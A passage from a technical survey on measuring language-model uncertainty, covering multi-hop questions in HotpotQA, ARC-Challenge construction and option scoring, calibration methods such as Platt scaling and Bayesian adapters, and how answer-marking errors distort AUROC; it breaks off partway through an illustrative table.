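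Papers don't always state whether the models were given the HotpotQA paragraphs. Wang and Zhang's description of their setup covers the sampling, prompts and judge, but not this. The models' high error rates on HotpotQA suggest a closed-book test. If so, the HotpotQA and CoQA results differ in more than the number of reasoning steps, because CoQA questions make little sense without the passage and the models were probably given it.

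### What a second step does to agreement

Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, the steps are independent, and a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. It answers 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of two-step questions correctly. Of the 36% it gets wrong, 20 percentage points come from mistakes at the first step and 16 from mistakes at the second after a correct first step. Accuracy would be 51% with three steps and 41% with four.

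How well sampling detects these errors depends on whether the model is confident or unsure when it makes them. In the table, the model answers a question about the Diamond Head Classic player and always has the right facts about whichever player it names. All the players are in the NBA, the American professional basketball league.

| Player named in the samples | Question asks for | Most common answer | Vote share | Entropy |
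|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Hield | Team | Kings (right) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always the same wrong player | Team | Another team (wrong) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hield half the time, five players from other teams a tenth each | Team | Kings (right) | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| The same mixture | League | NBA (right) | 1.0 | 0 |

If the model names the same wrong player every time, its answers agree as much as correct answers would. The entropy is high when the model can't identify the winner and names a different player almost every time.

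The last row shows that a second step can also hide doubt. If each player leads to only one answer, then

entropy of the final answers ≤ entropy of the players named

because different players can lead to the same answer but one player can't lead to two. Comparing only final answers therefore understates how unsure the model was about the first step. In the league question this does no harm to the answer, but if most of the wrong players shared a team, their votes would add up to a confident wrong one.

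Firm mistakes may help explain why Hamidieh and colleagues gained most on HotpotQA by comparing a model's answers with those of other models.

### Comparison questions with two possible answers

In a sample of 100 HotpotQA answers, 6% were yes or no. Many other comparison questions have only two plausible answers because they name both, as in "Who is older, A or B?" A model's sampled answers to these questions agree by chance about as often as on a yes/no question, even though the answer is a name, which a researcher may count as free text.

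This can raise AUROC without any ability to spot errors. Yang and colleagues' accuracies imply that about 20% of the development questions are comparisons. Imagine a closed-book model that gets half of these right by guessing and 20% of the bridge questions right from memory, for an overall accuracy of 26%. Now take a score that gives every comparison question low uncertainty and every bridge question high uncertainty. Out of 100 questions:

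| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison (low uncertainty) | 10 | 10 |
| Bridge (high uncertainty) | 16 | 64 |

AUROC = (64 × 10 + ½ × (64 × 16 + 10 × 10)) / (74 × 26) = 0.62

The score depends only on the question's type, so within each type its AUROC is 0.5. The five uncertainty methods that Moskvoretskii and colleagues selected had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.70 on HotpotQA, at an accuracy close to the imaginary model's. Some of that performance could come from telling bridge questions apart from comparison questions. Reporting AUROC for each type would show whether it does.

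### Questions that need only one step

Many HotpotQA questions take fewer steps to answer than they appear to. One example is the question of which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed "The Cobra". Yang and colleagues classify it as requiring a check of several properties, but the nickname alone identifies Dave Parker.

HotpotQA's creators estimated that 6% of the questions need only one paragraph. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) argue in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that the true share is much higher. Their model, designed for single-step reasoning, scored 67 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, about as well as the best multi-hop models of the time. People who hadn't seen all the necessary paragraphs still answered over 80% of the questions. Often the question asks for a specific kind of thing and the text contains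 only one candidate.

A right answer doesn't show that the model got each step right either. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split HotpotQA questions into their steps and found that several leading models failed many of the single-step questions even when they had answered the full question correctly. The 80% calculation is therefore a guide to questions that really need two steps, and we can't work out how reliable each step is from HotpotQA's average accuracy.

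### Measuring uncertainty along a search

A model that searches can repeat an early mistake because its samples send similar queries and read the same documents. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, deliberately disturb the search to see whether the answer survives. After the model has produced its answer, their method picks one of three changes at random:

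- It rewords the search query at one step.
- It has the model treat the information found so far as unhelpful and search again.
- It has the model check the final answer against the question.

The model then continues from that point to a new answer. After several such runs, confidence is the share of new answers that match the original. In the basketball example, a second search might return the right player, which would lower the confidence in a wrong team.

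The method had an average AUROC of 0.82 across five search systems and three datasets, including HotpotQA, which was over 5% better than the best existing method. It produced confidence scores comparable to those of the other methods with about three runs instead of ten. Its runs covered 25 different documents per question, compared with 16. When the systems used the score to decide whether to decline a question, two measures of how well they decided improved by about 5%.

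Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, address the related problem that a model often carries a conclusion from one step to the next without the uncertainty attached to it. They trained a small estimator to predict errors from a model's internal activity over all its steps. On HotpotQA, it had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy and six other scores with both models they tested. Part of its advantage over semantic entropy may come from its training on 512 questions with correctness labels, since semantic entropy needs no labels.

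Their second method passes several candidate answers to the next step, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities when new evidence arrives. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several unstated steps, it had an AUROC of 0.687 with Qwen3-8B. Four other methods for carrying uncertainty between steps had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.60. The low AUROCs are consistent with the yes/no format, because two different chains of mistakes can easily end in the same "yes".

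*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) combines separate scores for the planning, answering and checking stages of a search system. Its test included 200 HotpotQA questions, on which AUROC improved but the area under the accuracy-rejection curve fell, probably because accuracy on these questions was much lower.

### Deciding when to retrieve documents

A system can also use an uncertainty score to decide whether to search at all. Retrieval supplies missing facts, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that irrelevant or conflicting documents add uncertainty. Searching is worthwhile only if it removes more uncertainty than it adds. Consistent with this, *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) found that retrieval lowered accuracy on questions where the model was already fairly certain, and helped more as uncertainty rose.

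Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 27 uncertainty scores and eight more elaborate systems on six datasets. For each score, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B could answer a question correctly without searching. If the classifier predicted that it couldn't, the model searched Wikipedia once and answered again. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

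| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Searches per question | TriviaQA accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 28.6% | 0 | 63.6% | 0 |
| Always search once | 41.0% | 1 | 61.0% | 1 |
| Highest entropy of any word | 41.4% | 0.99 | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| Word overlap between samples | 41.0% | 0.95 | 64.6% | 0.22 |
| Search repeatedly while reasoning | 43.8% | 3.45 | 60.8% | 2.74 |

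On TriviaQA, using uncertainty scores to decide when to search avoided more than three quarters of the searches and gave better accuracy than either fixed rule. On HotpotQA, the best score triggered a search on 99% of the questions and led to two more correct answers out of 500 than always searching.

The difficulty of the questions explains much of the contrast. The model got 71.4% of the HotpotQA questions wrong without searching, so a classifier that always predicts "doesn't know" is 71.4% accurate. The trained classifiers were 72% to 73% accurate. A perfect classifier would have skipped the search on the 28.6% of questions that the model could already answer, but the trained classifiers' scores weren't good enough to identify many of them. The classifiers' AUROCs were only slightly lower than on TriviaQA, where they ranged from 0.71 to 0.74.

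A bridge question also often needs more than one search, because the system may not know what to look for second until it has read the first result. Searching repeatedly gave the best HotpotQA accuracy in the table, but it took more than three times as many searches. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) notes that most methods decide only whether to retrieve, and few decide how much.

Even repeated searches leave some errors. *PRISM* (2025), a search system built from several language-model agents, sometimes missed necessary evidence, and 90.4% of these failures were on bridge questions. If its test set had the usual 80% of bridge questions, it failed on them about 2.4 times as often as on comparison questions. On MuSiQue, a dataset with two to four steps per question, it had found all the evidence for about 53% of the questions it got wrong. More searching can't fix those errors, so a useful uncertainty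 score has to detect reading errors too.

### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Vendrow et al. (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave several leading models 250 HotpotQA questions with supporting text and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 66 questions as faulty or too open-ended and corrected the reference answers to six others, so 29% of the sample had a problem. The true share could be higher, because they did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with the reference answer.

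These faults accounted for 91% of the models' errors on the original questions. On the 184 that remained, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, so an uncertainty score had nothing to detect. When a strong model is given the paragraphs, an AUROC on the original questions therefore mostly measures how well the score picks out faulty questions. This is less of a problem in closed-book tests, because models make many more real errors on them.

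Some of the faults are only differences in naming. One question asks which Mexican and American actress Ethel Houbiers voices in French, and the reference answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault". A model that always answers "Salma Hayek" is correct and its low uncertainty is justified, but an exact-match rule marks it wrong.

Questions with several right answers reduce agreement between a model's answers. If a question fits two people, an accurate model may alternate between them, so its entropy is high although both answers are defensible. Of Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' 204 questions, 47 needed an extra detail to narrow them down, 13 needed better wording and 144 needed no change.

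Other reference answers have gone out of date. Yang and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from October 2017, and Hield left the Sacramento Kings in 2022. A closed-book model that names a later team is marked wrong, even if it is confident and followed both steps correctly.

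## Multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge

ARC-Challenge answers are easier to mark than HotpotQA answers because the model chooses from a short list of options and a program only has to compare letters. The questions come from school science exams. Clark and colleagues built the dataset at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), and ARC stands for AI2 Reasoning Challenge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the latest test in ARC-AGI, an unrelated series of abstract puzzle tests, and ARC-AGI scores are not comparable with ARC-Challenge scores.

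### How two simple programs selected the questions

Clark and colleagues collected 7,787 multiple-choice questions without diagrams, written for pupils aged about 8 to 13. They then ran two simple programs on every question. The first joined the question to each option in turn, searched 280 gigabytes of web text, and picked the option with the best-matching sentence. The second picked the option whose words most often appeared near the question's words. For two phrases x and y, it computed the pointwise mutual information:

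PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that both phrases occur within the same ten words. The value is high if the phrases appear together more often than by chance. The program averaged it over every pairing of a phrase from the question with a phrase from the option.

A question entered the Challenge set only if both programs got it wrong. The set excludes a question asking which property of air a barometer measures. Many web pages state that it is pressure, and "barometer" and "pressure" often occur together. The set includes a question asking which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking (luster). Clark and colleagues found no sentence that stated the answer, and "mineral" occurs unusually often near the wrong options "mass" and "hardness".

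The selection left 2,590 questions, with 1,119 for training, 299 for development and 1,172 for testing. In 2018, Clark and colleagues tried seven other systems, which scored between 20% and 27% on the test questions, where guessing gets 25%. The same systems scored between 36% and 63% on the questions that the selection excluded.

The selection favors questions whose wrong options have strong word associations with the question. A model that relied on such associations would therefore tend to be confidently wrong.

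### What fixed options change

When a model chooses from a list, each option is its own meaning group, so semantic entropy reduces to the entropy of the option counts. But the list hides some of the model's uncertainty, because a model that would give five different answers in free text may settle on one option if the others look worse. *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (2021) introduced a free-text version of ARC with 1,397 test questions. Running the same questions in both formats would show how much the options affect an uncertainty score.

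Fixed options also produce lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. A perfect uncertainty score can separate the known answers from the guesses, but it can't separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. If the model's accuracy is 34%, it knows 12% of the answers and guesses another 22% correctly. The best possible AUROC is then

12/34 + ½ × 22/34 = 0.68

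At 89% accuracy the same calculation gives 0.98, so lucky guesses matter mostly for weak models.

### Reading the option probabilities

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities often don't need to sample answers. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* that the default confidence score for multiple choice is the probability of the chosen option. They add that fixed options remove uncertainty about wording, leaving uncertainty about the facts.

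Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, show how to read these probabilities on an ARC-Challenge question about what contributes least to the weathering of rocks. Llama-3.2-3B first wrote a short explanation without naming a letter. The researchers then added the words "Final answer (one letter only):" and read the model's probabilities for the next word or letter:

| Option | Probability | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
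|---|---|---|
| A. freezing | 0.254 | 0.26 |
| B. plant growth | 0.418 | 0.43 |
| C. rain | 0.198 | 0.21 |
| D. lightning (right) | 0.093 | 0.10 |

The model's most probable answer is wrong, but its probabilities show high uncertainty, with a confidence of only 0.43 and an entropy of 1.26 out of a possible 1.39. Votes would be a noisier measure of this uncertainty. If we drew five answer letters from these probabilities, plant growth would get at least three votes 38% of the time, which would look like moderate agreement.

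The probabilities depend on the explanation that precedes them, so Huang and colleagues sample several explanations and combine the probabilities that follow each. They aim to find the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct, with as few explanations as possible. On 100 ARC-Challenge questions, with at most 128 explanations each, their method found this answer in 74.5% of runs with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 55.6% for the better of two methods that used only the chosen letters. With Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 97.5% and 97.1%.

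Reading the probabilities helps more when the model is still undecided after its explanation. Suppose the four options have long-run shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. According to Huang and colleagues' theory, reading the probabilities cuts the minimum number of explanations by a factor of 13 if every explanation leads to exactly those probabilities, but saves nothing if each explanation makes the model certain of one option. Counting votes is therefore almost as good for a model that nearly always commits to one option after a long chain of reasoning.

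### When a letter preference looks like confidence

A model may prefer a certain letter or position regardless of the question. Imagine one that has no idea of the answer but gives a probability of 0.70 to whichever option comes first. It looks as confident as a model that really favors that option. Drawing more samples doesn't expose the difference, because every sample starts from the same prompt, but moving the options does:

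| Position of "luster" | Probability of "luster" if the model prefers the first position | Probability if it prefers "luster" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The average correctly shows that the first model is only guessing. Four runs with rotated options take about as much compute as four samples in a fixed order.

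*Measured or Real?* (2026) applies this kind of control to ARC with 15 open models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each question appears in 32 versions, which combine four option orders with four wordings of the instructions, both with and without two solved examples.

A model's tendency to choose answers in a particular position can also affect its accuracy. If the correct answers cluster in that position, the model scores higher without knowing more. Shen found that correct answers clustered this way in a version of TruthfulQA.

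### Scoring the options separately or together

Evaluations commonly determine a model's answer in one of two ways. Separate scoring places each option after the question, without the other options, and computes the probability the model assigns to the option's text. The most probable option counts as the answer. Joint scoring lists all the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to their letters.

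Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, found that the choice changes ARC-Challenge scores enormously. Llama 3.1 70B got 64% with separate scoring and 93% with joint scoring. Other models showed similar gains:

| Model | Options scored separately | Options seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.7% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 60.1% | 84.6% |
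| Yi 6B | 55.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 47.3% | 86.6% |

The ranking also changes. Qwen 14B comes last of the six models with separate scoring but overtakes three of them when the models see all the options.

One reason is that many questions make little sense without the answer options. For example, "puppy" is the right answer to a question about which item has the greatest mass if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the questions, and it put 31% of ARC-Challenge in this category. Qwen 14B gained 39 percentage points, so these questions can't account for the whole effect.

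Developers rarely state which method they used. Borchmann identified it by running the models both ways and checking which result matched the published score. The published score rose from 57.4% for Llama 2 70B to 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, but most of that 35-point increase came from a switch to joint scoring. When both models were scored the same way, the increase was 7 points with separate scoring and 12 with joint scoring.

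The choice between separate and joint scoring changes how many errors there are for an uncertainty test to detect. Llama 3.1 70B would get about 420 of the 1,172 test questions wrong under separate scoring and about 80 under joint scoring. Many of the extra errors would come from the model being unable to compare the options rather than from not knowing the science.

Separate scoring also makes confidence depend on wording. Longer options have lower probabilities, so researchers often adjust for length. *Arkios* (2026) reports that its small English-Nepali model answered 37.5% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly without the adjustment and 41.7% with it. The paper also withdraws an earlier figure of 43.4%, which came from a sample of 500 questions with no record of the adjustment used.

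### Where current models stand

ARC-Challenge is now easy for good models when they can see all the answer options. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4-26B-A4B got 92.2% of 500 questions right and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B got 90.6%. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than these, so they probably make few errors on the dataset. Even a model with 92% accuracy makes only about 94 errors on the full test set, so an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03.

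Much lower scores still appear, but they don't always reflect missing knowledge. In the same evaluation, Qwen3-8B scored 40.4% and Phi-4-Reasoning 27.4%, but *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports 78% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B after fine-tuning (further training on the task). The low scores may well come from unfinished reasoning or answers the marking program couldn't read.

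*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, lists scores between 38% and 60% for recent open base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. This is roughly the range to expect from separate scoring.

### Eleven small models state their confidence

Shen ran eleven open models on a laptop at a temperature of zero, and each gave an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Shen used 200 questions for fitting corrections and 1,271 for testing. The total, 1,471, equals the combined size of ARC-Challenge's development and test sets.

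| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.531 |
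| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.533 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.538 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.544 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |

Because the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, ECE mostly fell as accuracy rose. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which was more accurate than the 1.5B version but had a slightly higher ECE, probably because it stated higher confidence.

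Gemma3-12B's AUROC of 0.509 is indistinguishable from chance, given a standard error of about 0.03 with about 137 errors. Lucky guesses can't explain this result, because they would still allow an AUROC of about 0.98 at the model's accuracy. Only Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC above 0.6. One likely cause of the low AUROCs is that the models repeated a few round numbers. Over both of Shen's datasets, they used an average of about 20 different confidence values, which gave many right and wrong answers the same confidence.

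Llama3.2-1B's results need extra caution, because it often ignored the requested format and gave a usable confidence for only 72% of its answers.

Shen also tested whether the confidence could support a guarantee about the error rate. The system answers a question only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold and hands other questions to a person. A standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound, gives an upper limit on the true error rate for answered questions, based on the number of errors above the threshold among the 200 calibration questions. The limit holds with 95% confidence if future questions resemble the calibration questions. Shen made the calculation stricter to account for trying several thresholds.

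With a maximum error rate of 20%, two models qualified on ARC-Challenge. Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the test questions and got 8.1% of those wrong. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% and got 10.8% of those wrong, compared with 12.1% on all the questions. No model qualified at 10%, partly because the calibration set was small. Even 16 errors in 200 answers, or 8%, are compatible with a true error rate of about 12%. Gemma3-12B didn't qualify even at 20%, although it was more accurate on the test questions than Qwen2.5-7B. It may have had an unlucky calibration sample.

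### Why temperature scaling fails and Platt scaling works

For a stated confidence c and a constant T (unrelated to the sampling temperature), temperature scaling gives

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

Here logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds back into a probability. A confidence above 0.5 has positive log-odds, which stay positive when divided by any positive T. The corrected confidence can therefore approach 0.5 but never reach it.

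This is why a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time has an ECE of at least 0.5 minus its accuracy.

Platt scaling adds a second constant, b, which can shift all the log-odds below zero:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

For a model that is right about a quarter of the time, we might choose a = 0.1 and b = −1.29:

| Stated confidence | Temperature scaling, T = 10 | Temperature scaling, T = 100 | Platt scaling |
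|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

(The T = 100 column is rounded. All its values are slightly above 0.50.)

Three of Shen's models were right less than half the time on ARC-Challenge. For all three, the best temperature was at the top of the range that Shen searched, 100, and the remaining ECE was close to the theoretical limit:

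| Model | Limit (0.5 minus accuracy) | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.070 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.245 | 0.262 | 0.030 |

Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error, but it did so by giving almost every answer a confidence near the model's overall accuracy. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a rising step function instead of a curve. It gave similar ECEs but merged the roughly 20 confidence values into about five, which created more ties and left fewer thresholds to choose from.

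The limit of 0.5 applies to a single stated number. If a program can read the probabilities of all four options, it can divide their logarithms by T, exponentiate the results, and rescale them to add up to 1. A very high T then pushes every option's probability towards 0.25, so temperature scaling can correct much more overconfidence.

### Fine-tuned models with Bayesian adapters

Another group of studies fine-tunes models on ARC-Challenge's training questions and then checks their option probabilities. They usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B:

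output = W₀x + BAx

These small matrices are called an adapter. With only 1,119 training questions, the adapted model can become very overconfident. To address this, a Bayesian adapter replaces the single trained A and B with a probability distribution over possible values. The program draws several versions from it, often ten, and averages their probabilities for each answer option. When the versions disagree, the average is less extreme.

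Samplawski and colleagues compared such methods on models from the Qwen3 family. They report ECE and the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right option. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options 25% scores ln 4, or 1.39.

| Method | ECE, Qwen3-0.6B | Negative log-likelihood | ECE, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative log-likelihood |
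|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.363 | 3.96 | 0.200 | 1.97 |
| Ordinary adapter with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 1.06 | 0.064 | 0.66 |
| Average of ten ordinary adapters | 0.245 | 2.53 | 0.147 | 1.42 |
| Laplace | 0.057 | 1.03 | 0.183 | 0.74 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.63 |

(Laplace estimates the distribution around an adapter after training, while BLoB learns it during training.)

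With the ordinary adapter, Qwen3-0.6B got 60% of the questions right but had a far worse negative log-likelihood than a model that gives every option a 25% probability. It must have given the right option almost no probability on many of the questions it got wrong.

BLoB was better calibrated than temperature scaling on the smaller model and about equal on the larger one. It needs ten runs per question instead of the one that temperature scaling needs, but temperature scaling requires labeled questions held out from training. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is the simpler choice when calibration is the main goal. They found Bayesian adapters most useful when the model knew little about the subject and had few training examples.

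Larger models gain little from fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge. In one of Samplawski and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.8%, or about seven more questions out of 1,172. They argue that datasets with so little room for improvement mostly test calibration methods, and test them poorly, because a simple baseline does about as well as a complex method.

Newer papers continue to test adapters on ARC-Challenge. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.032, compared with 0.065 for a combination of two earlier methods. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tests an adapter on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama2-7B, using accuracy, ECE and negative log-likelihood. Like Samplawski and colleagues, it does not use AUROC, so its results don't show how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

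### Ranking options is not the same as finding errors

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 on ARC-Challenge, which looks better than any result in Shen's table. The method uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes between input and output. It takes the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong options from 50 labeled questions, then scores a new option by how far its hidden state lies in the direction of that average difference.

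Armstrong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 test questions and scored every option, 500 right and 1,499 wrong. The AUROC of 0.693 is the chance that a randomly chosen right option scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using the probability of the option's text as the score gave an AUROC of 0.578. An error-detection test uses only the option the model chose, whereas most of the wrong options here are ones it might never have chosen.

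The two tasks can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers four questions by picking the highest-scoring of four options. On three questions, the right option scores 0.9 and the others 0.1. On the fourth, a wrong option scores 0.9 and the others 0.1. Comparing all the right options with all the wrong ones gives an AUROC of 0.83. But the model's four chosen answers all score 0.9, so the AUROC for detecting its one error is 0.5.

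Armstrong and colleagues also use the direction to choose answers, which raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 61.1%, from 41.0% with a baseline that scored each option separately. But the same model got 66.5% in Shen's test, where it saw all the options and named a letter. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B were also more accurate in Shen's test than with the direction, though Llama3.2-1B was much less accurate.

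Eusebi and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict a model's errors from the probability of the chosen option and how the model's hidden activity changes from layer to layer. The classifier predicted errors better than that probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset, all with four-option questions. They did not include ARC-Challenge, but the same test would work there.

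The direction that Armstrong and colleagues learned on ARC-Challenge did not improve accuracy on free-text answers. They had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most probable answer. They attribute this to the format, because the sampled answers varied in length and were often full sentences, while the ARC options were short phrases.

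## How answers are marked right or wrong

The program mismarks an ARC-Challenge answer mainly when it can't find an answer letter in the model's output. Free text is harder to mark, because a right answer can take many forms and a wrong one can look much like the reference answer. The metrics are computed as if every mark were correct, so any marking mistake affects them.

### From exact match to LLM judges

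Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters. Word overlap is more lenient. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the answer n and the reference k, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + k)

This combines precision, L/n, with recall, L/k. Kuhn and colleagues accepted answers that scored above 0.3, although *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists their cut-off as 0.5.

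Embedding similarity uses a small language model to turn the answer and the reference into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and a value near 1 means that the texts are similar. An LLM judge takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and labels the answer right or wrong.

A model asked who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed* might answer correctly in a full sentence. Asked a CoQA-style question about whether Jenny liked her new room, it might correctly answer "She loved it".

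| Marking method | "The Eagle Has Landed was written by Jack Higgins" (reference: Jack Higgins) | "She loved it" (reference: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | right (0.36) | wrong (0) |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | wrong (0.36) | wrong (0) |
| Every reference word present | right | wrong |
| Embedding similarity | depends on the cut-off | probably wrong |
| LLM judge | right | right, if it reads the question |

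No ROUGE-L cut-off works for every answer. The wrong answer "Jack London" shares one of two words with the reference, "Jack Higgins", and scores 0.50, more than the correct full-sentence answer. Requiring every reference word would reject "Jack London" but accept "Jack Higgins or Jack London".

ROUGE-L also limits how long a right answer can be. An n-word answer that contains the whole k-word reference scores 2k / (n + k). With a two-word reference, such an answer scores above a cut-off of 0.3 only if it has at most 11 words, and above a cut-off of 0.5 only if it has at most five. With a one-word reference, the limits are five words and two.

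Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, on TriviaQA and two other datasets, to find out which marking methods match human judgment. LLM judges, including AlignScore, agreed best with the human marks, followed by the rule that every reference word must appear in the answer. Most of the other overlap and embedding rules agreed poorly, and their best cut-offs varied between datasets.

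Researchers still use all of these methods. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, some of which used several methods:

| Marking method | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | 39% |
| Word overlap | 28% |
| Exact or near-exact match | 21% |
| Similarity of meaning | 16% |
| Not identifiable | 10% |
| Human marking | 9% |

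Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic marking checked it against human marks.

### What random marking errors do to AUROC

A false fail is a right answer marked wrong, and a false pass is a wrong answer marked right. Santilli and colleagues derive how far these errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 if they have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

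where p is the share of passed answers that are really right, and q is the share of failed answers that are really wrong. The factor p + q − 1 is the same for every uncertainty method tested on those answers. As long as it is positive, random errors shrink the gaps between methods but don't change their order, apart from sampling noise.

Judge errors could explain much of the AUROC gap between TriviaQA and CoQA in Lin and colleagues' tests. Their judge disagreed with people 2% of the time on TriviaQA and 9% of the time on CoQA. If these disagreements were all random judge errors, equally likely for right and wrong answers, the degree score's true AUROCs with LLaMA would be about 0.97 on TriviaQA and 0.93 on CoQA, and the gap would shrink from 0.10 to about 0.03. This calculation is rough, since the human marks may also contain errors.

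Whether false fails or false passes do more damage depends on difficulty. In this table, the true AUROC is 0.85 and the judge makes only one kind of error:

| Judge's errors | Measured AUROC if 90% of answers are right | Measured AUROC if 20% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 10% of the right answers | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Passes 10% of the wrong answers | 0.85 | 0.75 |

If a strong model gets 10 of 100 easy questions wrong and the judge also marks 9 right answers wrong, almost half of the apparent errors are right answers. A strict rule therefore does the most harm when a strong model answers TriviaQA or CoQA, while wrong answers marked right matter more when a weak model answers HotpotQA from memory.

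### When answer length affects both the score and the mark

Marking errors can change how methods rank if they correlate with the uncertainty score, often because both depend on answer length. A score based on an answer's total probability treats long answers as more uncertain, and ROUGE-L often marks them wrong even when they are correct. The score then appears to predict wrong answers, although it only reflects their length.

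The eight invented answers below show how this happens. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long, so length is unrelated to correctness in this example. The marking rule accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score against a two-word reference is above 0.3, so it rejects every 12-word answer, even if it is correct. The last column gives an uncertainty score that doesn't depend on length.

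| Answer | Truth | Words | Mark | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 2 | right | 0.10 |
| 2 | right | 2 | right | 0.40 |
| 3 | right | 12 | wrong | 0.20 |
| 4 | right | 12 | wrong | 0.30 |
| 5 | wrong | 2 | wrong | 0.35 |
| 6 | wrong | 2 | wrong | 0.60 |
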